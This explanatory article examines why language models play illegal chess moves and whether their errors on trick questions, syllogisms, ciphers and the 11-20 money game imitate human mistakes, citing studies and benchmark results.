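"Amateur strength" fits GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which plays somewhat above the median Lichess player, and reasoning models in the middle of the table, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and o3. It overstates the strength of most chat models that answer without thinking, since many of them would lose by forfeit to anyone who knows how the pieces move.

The best reasoning models have chess ratings comparable to those of good to very strong club players. On chessbenchllm, their ratings convert to roughly 1760 FIDE for GPT-6 Astra, 1825 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its medium setting and 2130 for Gemini 4 Carbon. These are well below a grandmaster's 2500 but far above the average online player's rating. The conversion relies on a survey of players, and the models earned their ratings against engines and other models. The site's developer expects language models to do worse against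 people, who are better at finding and exploiting weaknesses.

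## Why language models make illegal and incoherent moves

Recorded chess games contain almost no illegal moves, because online sites reject them and tournament players who make one take it back and play another. A model that matched the records perfectly would therefore almost never play an illegal move, however weak the recorded players were. So although imitating weak players can explain why a model loses its queen, it can't explain illegal moves such as trying to move the queen after it has been captured.

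### Rebuilding the board from a list of moves

A move list shows where pieces went, so a reader has to work out where they are now. Most of the experiments below use UCI (Universal Chess Interface) notation, which shows even less than PGN because it gives only the square a piece leaves and the square it lands on. A knight's move from g1 to f3 is written `g1f3`, which doesn't identify the piece as a knight.

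Here are three ways to continue the opening from the first section. In each, White has just pushed a pawn to d4, and Black wants to answer with `c6d4`.

| Moves so far | Is `c6d4` legal? |
|---|---|
| `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 g8f6 d2d4` | Yes, the knight on c6 takes the pawn |
| `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 d7d6 d2d4` | No, White's bishop pins the knight to the king |
| `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 a7a6 b5c6 d7c6 d2d4` | No, White has taken the knight and a pawn now stands on c6 |

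The first two lists differ by a single move. In the first game, a black pawn on d7 shields the king from the bishop on b5. In the second, that pawn is on d6, so only the knight stands between the bishop and the king, and it can't legally move. All three openings are sound, and a knight on c6 often takes a pawn on d4. A model that relied only on which moves tend to follow which would treat `c6d4` as plausible in all three games.

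Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) tested for this difficulty in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They gave a network the start of a game and the starting square of the next move, such as `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1`, and looked at which square it predicted next. The bishop on f1 can move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network predicts g1, it may not have tracked which piece is on f1, since bishops don't move sideways. If it predicts g2, it may not have tracked White's pawn there.

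The researchers trained a network with the design of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 games. The test positions came 51 to 100 moves into games whose exact openings were not in the training data. With 200,000 games, the network located pieces and predicted legal moves with high accuracy, but it did worse with fewer. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely moves it was choosing between, fell from 23.6 with the smallest training set to 7.7 with the largest.

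For some networks, a random share of the training moves also included a letter for the moving piece. This reduced perplexity from 23.6 to 15.9 on the smallest set but only from 7.7 to 7.4 on the largest, so a network with enough games seems to learn most of this information without the letters. The letters also let the researchers test the networks more directly, by entering N after the same six moves and checking whether the network output a square with a knight on it. The network with the most data always output a square holding a movable piece of the right kind.

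The networks needed the whole game to do this. Results were clearly worse when Toshniwal and colleagues used designs that only approximate looking back over all the earlier text. Losing track of a single capture is enough to misplace a piece for the rest of the game. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) identifies another error, moving a piece through an occupied square. A network can make this mistake even when it correctly represents the moving piece's position and how that piece moves.

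### Illegal moves and unpopular ones

Ordinary training provides no separate signal for the rules of chess. Illegal moves and legal moves that nobody would choose both have a frequency of zero in game records, and next-token prediction lowers the probability of both in the same way. A network trained on human games therefore has to infer which moves are legal from how often people play them.

The board game Othello makes it possible to separate the two. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each new disc flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. A move list names only the squares where players put discs, so a disc can change colour several times without the list showing it. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a GPT-style network that learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy from such lists alone, with no information about the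 rules or the shape of the board. Othello has far too many possible games for the network to have memorised them.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied a version of Othello-GPT trained on games of randomly chosen legal moves. No legal move is more popular than another in those games, so the network only has to learn which moves are legal. Researchers have found that linear probes, like the ones Karvonen used on his chess networks, can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations. Several groups argue that the network uses this board representation to choose its moves, although another group found the representation fragmented.

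More recently, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) studied larger models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Without using labelled examples, they tested whether the models' internal features correspond to the board, and report accuracies of up to 99 per cent. The features were also very similar across models, which would be surprising if each model had learned its own collection of tricks.

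### A partial board or none

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, takes illegal moves as a sign that these systems have no proper model of the world. On this view, a network stores many associations between moves and plays legal moves when the game resembles ones it has seen. The other view is that the network tracks the board, but only partly and unreliably.

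If a language model has no internal representation of the board, its share of legal moves should fall sharply soon after a game leaves the training data, and changing what was taken for such a representation should have no sensible effect on its moves. If it has a partial representation, most of its moves should stay legal in new positions, and its errors should be concentrated where the board is hard to track, so a deliberate search should find those weak spots.

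Karvonen's results count against the first reading, at least for networks trained on chess alone. Nearly all of his larger network's moves were legal in games that, by the tenth turn, no longer matched any game in the training data. When he deleted a piece from the network's internal representation of the board, its moves changed to fit the new position.

But a model can pass tests like these and still have a badly inconsistent board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases stricter tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory. Under the theorem, two sequences lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. In chess, `b8c6 f1b5 d7d6` and `d7d6 f1b5 b8c6`, played after `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3`, lead to the same position, so a model with a coherent board should accept the same moves after both. It should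 also distinguish the first two games in the table above, because `c6d4` is legal in only one of them.

Vafa and colleagues tried such measures on models of game playing, logic puzzles and navigation. The models did well on the usual tests but were much less coherent on the new ones. This incoherence also made them fragile, so they could fail at a slightly different task in the same domain.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks with 86 million parameters each and tested whether an opponent could get them to make an illegal move. The opponent played White, made only legal moves, and succeeded against every network. The table shows how often networks with ordinary next-token training made an illegal move against two opponents that weren't trying to cause one.

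| Training games | Against random legal moves | With the network's own favourite legal moves for White |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 95.4% of games | 41.9% |
| 10 million random games | 67.3% | 17.2% |
| 500,000 high-quality games | 82.3% | 51.3% |
| 8 million games with Stockfish as White | 14.9% | 19.0% |
| 16 million Lichess games | 10.7% | 28.7% |

The most damaging opponent used the network's probabilities to choose the legal move after which an illegal reply was most likely. It forced an illegal move in 97.2 per cent of games against the network trained on 10 million random games. The same network made an illegal move in 17.2 per cent of games when White played the moves the network rated most probable. An average legality rate therefore shows little about how a model will do against an opponent trying to make it fail.

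Balogh and Jelasity also tried to teach the rules directly. They trained half the networks to spread their probability evenly, first over the squares with a movable piece and then over the squares the chosen piece could go to. This should have removed the confusion between illegal and unpopular moves. Against the two opponents in the table, these networks made an illegal move in at least 79 per cent of games, regardless of their training data. A likely reason is that an even split leaves no clear favourite. If ten pieces can move, each starting square should get only 10 per cent, so a small error can rank an illegal choice first. A network that imitates people usually has one or two favourites far ahead of the rest, so it can stay legal by playing popular moves even if it hasn't learned well what else the rules allow.

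Balogh and Jelasity's other result is harder to reconcile with Karvonen's. One opponent chose the moves that would cause the most errors in the board a probe reads from the network. If the network relied on that board, these moves should have led it to make more illegal moves. But in networks trained on random games with next-token prediction, they caused fewer illegal moves than randomly chosen moves did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks, the board found by the probe has no causal role in the prediction. However, they probed the last layer, and the network may have used the information in earlier layers.

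The evidence suggests that networks trained on chess or Othello represent the board internally, though only partially and unreliably. Part of the dispute is about what should count as a world model. If Marcus's standard is an internal board that stays correct in every legal position, none of these 24 networks meets it. There is much less direct evidence about how general models such as GPT-5 or Claude represent the board, and they may not work like a small network trained only on chess.

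### How one mistake leads to more

Imitation learning, or behavioural cloning, has a well-known weakness in any task with many steps. The imitator learns from situations the expert got into. When it makes a mistake, it may reach a situation the expert would have avoided, where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) describes how these mistakes can grow, with a small error leading to an unseen state, then a larger error and more unseen states.

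In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the imitator's average chance per step of choosing differently from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert's own play reaches. Over T steps, the chance of a first mistake adds up to at most εT. In the worst case the imitator never recovers and pays the full cost on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. This gives

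expected extra cost ≤ εT × T = εT²

If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the total would be at most εT. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 40 steps, εT is 0.4 and εT² is 16. Doubling the length of the task doubles εT and quadruples εT². *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that Ross and Bagnell also showed that nobody can improve the quadratic bound for behavioural cloning without further assumptions. The bound describes the worst case, and an imitator that soon gets back to familiar situations will do much better.

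Chess fits the assumptions only roughly. People choose different moves in the same position, so even a perfect imitator would often disagree with any particular player. ε therefore has to measure how far the model's probabilities are from the mixture. Illegal moves don't carry over as the argument describes, because the program running the game rejects them before they change the position. The mistakes that carry over are strange but legal moves. They lead to positions that people rarely reach, where a partial board may be less accurate.

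The table of illegal moves gives mixed support to the idea that unfamiliar positions cause illegal moves. Random moves by White soon produce positions that no sensible players would reach, and the network trained on 500,000 high-quality games made more illegal moves when White played randomly than when White played the network's own favourite moves. The networks trained on Stockfish and Lichess games made fewer illegal moves against random play. Those games may have ended sooner, leaving less time for an error, but unfamiliar positions are clearly not the whole explanation.

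The standard remedy is to train the imitator on situations that its own actions lead to. In a method called DAgger, the imitator acts, an expert says what to do in the situations that come up, the imitator trains on those answers along with the earlier data, and the process repeats. For a chess model, this would mean having it play games and asking strong players for a move in each position it reached. The model would then have examples of how to recover from its mistakes.

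*How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) gives a bound proportional to μT instead of T², where μ measures how much worse a single mistake can make the outcome if the expert plays on afterwards. If the expert can repair most mistakes, μ is small and the improvement is large. But even a grandmaster who takes over can't undo the loss of a queen, and in such cases μ can be as large as the number of steps left. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) likewise finds that being able to question the expert doesn't help in the worst case.

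DAgger has nevertheless done better than plain imitation in many practical studies. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) lists several of them but cautions that task length may not be the reason. The extra training might, for example, give the imitator better internal features.

### What a small error rate does to a whole game

Even if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes, a low rate of illegal moves would ruin many games. On chessbenchllm, a second illegal move loses the game. The count probably runs through the whole game rather than resetting each turn, since the site's rules refer to FIDE's.

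Suppose a model's moves are legal with probability p, independently of each other, and a game lasts 40 moves. The model avoids a forfeit if it makes no illegal move or exactly one, so

chance of a forfeit = 1 − p^40 − 40(1 − p)p^39

At a legality rate of 93.4 per cent, the chance of two or more illegal moves in a 40-move game is 1 − 0.065 − 0.184, or about 75 per cent. At 99.6 per cent, it is 1 − 0.852 − 0.137, or about 1 per cent. On average, a model makes 2.6 illegal moves per game at the first rate and one every six games at the second.

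The next table applies the formula to legality rates from the site's November 2026 ranking.

| Model | Legal at first attempt | Forfeits in 40 moves, by the formula | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 99.8% | 0.3% | 13 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 99.6% | 1% | 118 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 99.5% | 2% | 61 |
| o3 | 99.2% | 4% | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 (no thinking) | 97.5% | 26% | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (high) | 96.2% | 45% | 17 |
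| Claude Opus 4.6 (no thinking) | 93.4% | 75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (no thinking) | 90.1% | 92% | 30 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 47.8% | over 99.9% | 299 |

At GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's rate of illegal moves, about 15 per cent of 40-move games would contain at least one. This is close to what Acher found in 2023, when 16 per cent of the games he ran contained an illegal move.

Real games differ from the formula, partly because many end before 40 moves, often when the opponent forfeits first. GPT-5 on its minimal setting has a legality rate of 91.9 per cent and should forfeit about 85 per cent of long games, yet it won 138 of its 214 games. If the site restarts its count of illegal moves each turn, a model with a legality rate of 93.4 per cent would forfeit only about 16 per cent of games.

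Illegal moves probably also cluster, because a model that has lost track of a piece is likely to make another illegal move for the same reason. Clustering reduces forfeits for a model that averages 2.6 illegal moves a game, because more of its games have none, but increases them for a model that averages one every six games, because a second illegal move becomes more likely after the first.

A high legality rate doesn't make a model strong, since even a player that picks legal moves at random never makes an illegal one. GPT-5 on its medium setting has a legality rate that rounds to 100 per cent over 22 games, but its chess rating is more than 500 points below that of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

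### Giving the model the board

The models on chessbenchllm get the current board each turn and don't have to rebuild the position from the moves. Many still make illegal moves, so losing track of a long game is only part of the problem.

Language models can have trouble reading a position from a FEN string. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested 15 models on 3,500 questions about chess positions, from listing the legal moves to judging who is winning. Adding a list of which piece stands on which square raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score from 14.5 to 23.5 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1 to 31.0. The list only repeated information already in the FEN string, so the models must have been failing to extract it from the string.

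GPT-5 with thinking was the best model and answered 97 per cent of the questions about basic rules and board positions correctly, but it still misread some boards. One question included the row `p2bp1Np`, in which the digits give the number of empty squares and the white knight is on the seventh square, g6. GPT-5 put the knight on f6, as if it had skipped the 1, and then described an attack on it there.

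A list of legal moves should make the task easier still, since the model only has to copy one. In the LLM Chess experiments, removing the list hurt Grok 3 Mini far more than o4-mini, which could evidently work out most legal moves itself. But Kolasani and colleagues also saw models request the list, receive it and then choose a move that wasn't on it.

The most common fault in those games was a response in which the program could find no valid action. Such responses made up 62 per cent of the mistakes that Kolasani and colleagues counted, and illegal moves made up the other 38 per cent. A model that answers with a paragraph of chess advice when the program expects a single command may still be tracking the pieces correctly.

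Adding a list of earlier moves to a prompt that already showed the current board reduced o4-mini's blunder rate from 11.2 to 1.6 per cent of its moves, and Grok 3 Mini's from 9.1 to 3.5 per cent. A chess engine would gain almost nothing from the list, because the position already contains nearly everything that matters. One explanation is that the list makes the prompt look more like a game record, a change that also helped GPT-4o.

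### When the commentary and the move disagree

A model often explains its move in fluent chess language that doesn't match the position on the board. The explanation and the move are both predicted text, and the game program checks only the move. Human commentators usually write with the position in front of them, so their remarks tend to be true. A model can learn which remarks are common in similar positions without checking whether they are true of the current one.

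The order of the move and its explanation also matters. If the model writes its move first, the explanation can't have influenced the choice and can only make it sound reasonable. If the model writes its analysis first, the analysis becomes part of the context for the move, but the move may still not follow from it. Wen and colleagues list correct analysis followed by a wrong final move as one of GPT-5's four common types of failure.

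Their published example shows a different error. GPT-5, playing Black, answers `c4c3`, and its explanation describes a rook on c4 taking White's queen on c3. The piece on c4 is actually a black pawn, as the FEN row `1rp1P2P` shows, and a pawn can't capture straight ahead, so the move is illegal. The model had also considered a rook sacrifice on b3, which was legal and would have won the queen, but rejected it because the imaginary capture looked better. Its reasoning is sensible for the board it described, so the error is hard to spot without setting up the position.

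Such an error can also carry over to later turns. chessbenchllm gives each model its own earlier reasoning along with the new position, so if a model invents a rook on one turn, its context on the following turn contains both the reasoning that mentions the rook and a FEN string that contradicts it.

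## Human-like mistakes in reasoning questions and strategic games

Language models can't have copied their illegal chess moves from people, but most of their mistakes are harder to trace. If a model's output says that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis, the mistake could come from text written by people who believe it, or it could be a guess based on little information about joints.

If a model makes mistakes because it imitates people, it should miss the same questions as people, give the same wrong answers and give them about as often. Missing the same questions is weak evidence by itself, since some questions are hard for any system with limited ability. Giving the same wrong answers is stronger evidence, because a question usually has many possible wrong answers but only one or two that tempt people.

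How often a model that imitates people will repeat their mistakes depends on the temperature. If 55 per cent of people give the tempting wrong answer to a question, a model that predicts people perfectly will give that answer 55 per cent of the time at temperature 1. Near temperature 0 it will give that answer every time, as in the trap position. A model can therefore be wrong much more often than people and still be imitating them.

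### Misconceptions and superstitions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely in the model's training text, and contrasts it with a failure to learn. For example, GPT-3 answered 14,812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. Hardly anybody has written that wrong answer, so a model that fits its training text better should make fewer errors like it. But it should produce more imitative falsehoods, because it also gets better at predicting the false things people write.

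To test this, they wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracy theories. One question was "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest, with 175 billion parameters, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

GPT-3's best result was 58 per cent truthful answers, with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful. The human score of 94 per cent comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with access to the internet. That score reflects how well a careful person can do by looking up answers. Because it doesn't measure how many people believe each misconception, the study can show that models repeat people's errors, but not that they make them as often as people do.

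Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where no model did significantly better than guessing. Evasive answers might explain some of the gap on the original version, since "no comment" counts as truthful and the smaller models' answers were less informative, but the multiple-choice version leaves no room for evasion.

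A more serious worry is that questions chosen to trip up one large model might make large models look bad for reasons unrelated to imitation. Lin and colleagues tried out many questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them first. But GPT-Neo/J, which they had not used to choose the questions, showed the same trend. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the form of the questions was not the problem.

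Some of the false answers are common in text but are not common beliefs. When asked for a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire in real life, GPT-3's answer was to invite them in and stake them. Few people would seriously say this, but most text about vampires is fiction, so here the model resembles the average text on a subject more than the average person.

The main results come from models released between 2019 and 2021. Lin and colleagues added newer models in an appendix, and these scored higher, though still well below the human participant. They expected training on something other than imitation to help more than increasing model size. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so a current reasoning model may have seen them in training. A high score today wouldn't show that the model avoids misconceptions its training didn't specifically correct.

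### Trick questions

A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. How much is the camera? Many people subtract $1 from $1.40 and say 40 cents. The answer is 20 cents, because the potato then costs $1.20 and the total is $1.40.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave 150 questions of this kind to OpenAI models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. They wrote new versions of three well-known puzzles so that a model couldn't repeat an answer it had seen. They also gave 500 people one question of each type, then excluded 45 who admitted to using outside help.

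The smallest models mostly gave answers that made little sense, such as GPT-1's "a lot". They gave the tempting wrong answer less than 5 per cent of the time. That rate rose to 21 per cent for a mid-sized GPT-3 model and 70 to 90 per cent for the largest GPT-3 models, then fell sharply with ChatGPT.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
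| GPT-3 (davinci-003), told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The GPT-3 results fit imitation well. The model has to understand a trick question before it can make the mistake that people make, and once it understands the question, it gives the same wrong answer they do. It gives that answer more often than people do, which also fits imitation, because Hagendorff and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where a good imitator should exaggerate the most common answer.

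Another explanation is that the model and people take the same shortcut independently. Subtracting one price from the other is easier than solving an equation, and a model that answers immediately can do little calculation. GPT-3's response to being told to use algebra also fits this explanation. Its tempting wrong answers fell by 51 points, but its correct answers rose by only 23. The rest became other mistakes, which suggests that it was trying to do algebra and often failing.

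ChatGPT usually wrote out its working without being told to, but this doesn't fully explain its improvement. When Hagendorff and colleagues told it to give only the shortest possible answer, GPT-3.5 did about as well as before, while GPT-4 fell from 95 to 88 per cent correct and gave the tempting wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. Both models must have learned something that worked even without written steps.

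Exposure to similar puzzles is a likely source. When Hagendorff and colleagues put solved examples before each question, GPT-3 quickly stopped giving the tempting wrong answers. On one type of question, two examples raised its accuracy from 2 to 92 per cent, a less impressive gain than it sounds because the correct answer is a number already in the question. On price puzzles like the one about the camera, about 30 examples raised its accuracy from 0 to 78 per cent.

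Even when a later model fails on a puzzle like this, the mistake may not be a human one. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 about a pen and a pencil that cost $2.50 together, with the pen $2 cheaper. The pen costs 25 cents, and the tempting wrong answer is 50 cents. When GPT-4 had to answer before explaining, it said $1.25, half the total. Its explanation then correctly put the pencil at $2.25, but gave $2.25 minus $2 as $1.25. When GPT-4 had to explain first, it set up the same equations and found the pencil's price without trouble. This is one example, but it shows a kind of error that imitation of people doesn't explain well. The first answer had become part of the context, and the rest of the text had to fit it.

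Language models had almost solved trick questions of this type before the first reasoning models appeared, but other human biases have lasted longer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes a comparison of eight biases across many models, whose answers matched the bias in 18 to 57 per cent of cases. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were more resistant to framing, where people judge the same facts differently depending on the wording. For example, a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate sounds better than one that kills 10 per cent of patients. The two models showed no comparable improvement on the other biases.

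So training a model to reason at length doesn't remove human-like biases in general, and a model that loses a bias doesn't always become accurate. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* points out that earlier studies don't always distinguish a model that ignores a misleading cue from one that overreacts to it and moves the other way. Neither model would be imitating people, but only the first would be right.

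### When the conclusion is believable

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. Many people accept the argument that all students read, some people who read also write essays, and so some students write essays. Far fewer accept the argument that all students read, some people who read are professors, and so some students are professors. The two arguments have the same form, and neither is valid, because the readers who write essays or are professors might not include any students.

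In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) wrote new arguments of this kind and gave them to people and to several language models. The models included Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which plays chess much better than its successors. Some arguments had believable conclusions, some had unbelievable ones, and some used made-up words.

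The people and all of the models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. Their main error was to call an argument valid because its conclusion was true. Even among arguments of the same kind, the models tended to fail on the ones that people failed on. The models were also less confident on arguments that took people longer to judge.

The effect was smaller on easier questions. When told to suppose that puddles are bigger than seas, people and models could usually tell that seas would then be smaller than puddles. Further training on instructions made no consistent difference on any task, so this bias is not limited to base models.

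A third task gave a different result. In the Wason selection task, a person sees four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7 and hears the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The person must choose the cards that could show the rule to be false. The correct choices are D and 7, since a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Turning over the 3 can't help, because the rule allows any letter there, but most people choose D and 3, the two cards the rule mentions.

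People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. They check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, the equivalent of choosing D and 7. Lampinen and colleagues found that models also tended to do better with realistic rules. But the models were right more often than people. When they were wrong, they made the popular human choice less often than people did and more often chose a card like the F, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back.

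On this task, the models therefore struggle with the same problems as people but don't favour the same mistake. This is evidence against direct copying, but it isn't decisive. Lampinen and colleagues adjusted each answer's probability to offset the model's general preference for some answers over others, and without that adjustment the errors sometimes looked more human.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways a model could pick up the belief bias. It could copy bad arguments that people wrote. Or it could learn from text which statements are usually true, and favor those statements when the logic is hard to follow. This second way could produce the bias even if the text contained no bad arguments. In that case, the model and people make the same mistake because both have a lot of knowledge about the world and are weak at abstract logic. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would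 have to train models on text with and without bad arguments, which is close to an experiment that Lampinen and colleagues propose.

None of these models was a reasoning model, and the test compared the probabilities of ready-made answers, so they had no chance to reason before answering. People who spent longer on the card task did better, so extra reasoning might help models too, though the comparison of eight biases is a reason not to assume this.

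### Why GPT-4 could count three letters back but not two

Julius Caesar wrote messages in a cipher that shifts every letter three places along the alphabet. To decode a message, you count three letters back. A shift of two is no harder to decode, but McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded 76 per cent of sentences with a shift of three and 2 per cent with a shift of two.

They had expected a result like this because of how language models are trained. Shifts of three are common online because Caesar used them, and shifts of 13 are common because web forums use them to hide spoilers and jokes. A shift of one is also common, but other shifts are rare. GPT-4 decoded at least half the sentences with each of the three common shifts and fewer than 3 per cent with any other.

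The same thing happened with other pairs of tasks that are about equally difficult.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 correct | Rare version | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | shift of 1 | 82% | shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join letters from a list of words | first letters | 76% | second letters | 3% |
| Calculate from a formula | 9/5 of a number, plus 32 | 33% | 7/5 of a number, plus 31 | 0% |
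| Sort words | alphabetical | 80% | reverse alphabetical | 32% |
| Sort numbers | ascending | 82% | descending | 80% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last row is a useful check because people write about ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 had no trouble with either.

Accuracy depends on the answer as well as the task. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of sentences when the answer was ordinary English and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. One unlikely sentence was a question about whether some people are building a bridge of their owl, and the models tended to change the last word to "own". In the cipher, "owl" is `bjy` and "own" is `bja`, so the correct answer depends on a single letter.

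Bayes' rule shows how a predictor can make this mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "own" is 1,000 times as common as "owl" in such a sentence, and that the model's decoding of the letters favours "owl" by 20 to 1. The combined odds are 1,000 to 20, or 50 to 1, in favour of "own". If the model decoded more reliably and favoured "owl" by 100,000 to 1, the combined odds would be 100 to 1 in favour of "owl". The likelihood of a word in text therefore decides the answer only when the model's decoding is unreliable.

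This effect comes from training on human text, but the mistakes needn't be ones that people make. When GPT-4 tried to decode a message written in a cipher with a shift of eight, it turned a sentence about there being another reason into "Say what you, think and then be silent." A person who couldn't decode the message would more likely give up or write down a jumble of letters. GPT-4 also gave no indication that it had failed. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to rate the difficulty of 15 questions it had just got wrong, it rated every one 1 out of 10.

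McCoy and colleagues did not test people on these tasks, so the comparison with humans is partly a guess. They expect that how common something is also affects people, but less than it affects models. For example, a person might well read "owl" as "own", but it is much harder to believe that many people could count back three letters but not two.

A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did far better on the rare tasks than earlier models had. It also did about as well on them as on the common ones, partly because the tests had become too easy. On a harder sorting test, where every word began with the letter i, it was clearly better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. It also did worse with a shift of 12 than with a shift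 of 13, unless the answer was a very ordinary sentence.

o1 was still much less accurate when the answer was unlikely. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. It also tended to write more hidden working when the answer was unlikely. It joined the first letters of words correctly every time and the second letters 99.9 per cent of the time, but it used far more tokens on the second letters, which was the only sign that they were harder.

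McCoy and colleagues can only guess at the cause, because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. The model may be biased toward likely text as it writes each step, or it may compare several lines of reasoning and select the one with the most plausible result.

The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B offers some support for the second idea. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (May 2025) tested both models on shift ciphers that used nonsense words, and reports that they often expressed doubt about their answers because the output made no sense in English. QwQ-32B failed on random nonsense words. R1 decoded its message correctly despite expressing doubt, but when it had to encode a message, it got the steps right and then gave the wrong final answer. The R1 results come from single attempts, so they don't show how often these problems occur.

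These models are old by the standards of late 2026. A current model that can run a short program could decode any shift cipher without relying on which text is likely, and McCoy and colleagues suggest this remedy. But a preference for likely text could last longer on questions that no program can settle.

### Asking for 11 to 20 shekels

In strategic games, the best choice depends on what other people will do, so imitating people is not always the best way to play. *The 11-20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduced a game in which two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Both get what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 extra shekels.

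A player who doesn't think about the opponent asks for 20. One who expects the opponent to ask for 20 asks for 19 and collects 39. One who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. Economists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps, so 20 is level 0 and 17 is level 3.

No single request is stable, because there is nearly always a better reply to it. The equilibrium is a mixture of requests that gives neither player a reason to change. It can be worked out from the fact that asking for 20 always pays exactly 20, so every other request in use must also pay 20 on average. If p(20) is the chance that the opponent asks for 20, then

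19 + 20 × p(20) = 20

which makes p(20) 5 per cent. The same calculation for a request of 18 gives p(19) = 10 per cent, and it continues in steps of five up to p(16) = 25 per cent. That leaves 25 per cent for 15. A request of 14 would then pay only 14 + 5, or 19, so nobody makes it.

| Request | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium share | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

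Half of the equilibrium requests are four or five steps down, but Arad and Rubinstein concluded that almost all of their players reasoned no more than three steps. The typical human request was 17.

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, gave the same instructions to eight models from early 2024, 1,000 times each, and compared their choices with those of the original 108 players. GPT-4, both Claude 3 models and most of the others tended to ask for 19 or 20. That is at least two steps of reasoning short of the typical person, and it costs money. Against someone who asks for 17, asking for 19 or 20 pays only that amount, while asking for 16 pays 36.

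GPT-3.5 was the exception, with choices more varied than people's. No model's choices matched the human distribution. Gao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which should make a model's choices less varied than those of the people it imitates. But they got about the same results at temperature 1, so the sampling temperature doesn't explain the mismatch.

Changes to the rules also affected the models differently from people. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. People then chose 19 more often and reasoned less deeply overall. GPT-3.5 moved toward 12, which is eight steps down from 20, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change.

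The models' explanations suggest several reasons for their choices, but may not describe what produced them. Claude 3 Opus sometimes said it asked for a high number to be fair to the other player, a motive that may come from training on human feedback. Both Claude models sometimes got the rule backwards, giving the bonus to whoever asked for one shekel more. GPT-4 said it chose 19 to avoid a loss, but it made the same choice in a variant where a lower request cost nothing extra.

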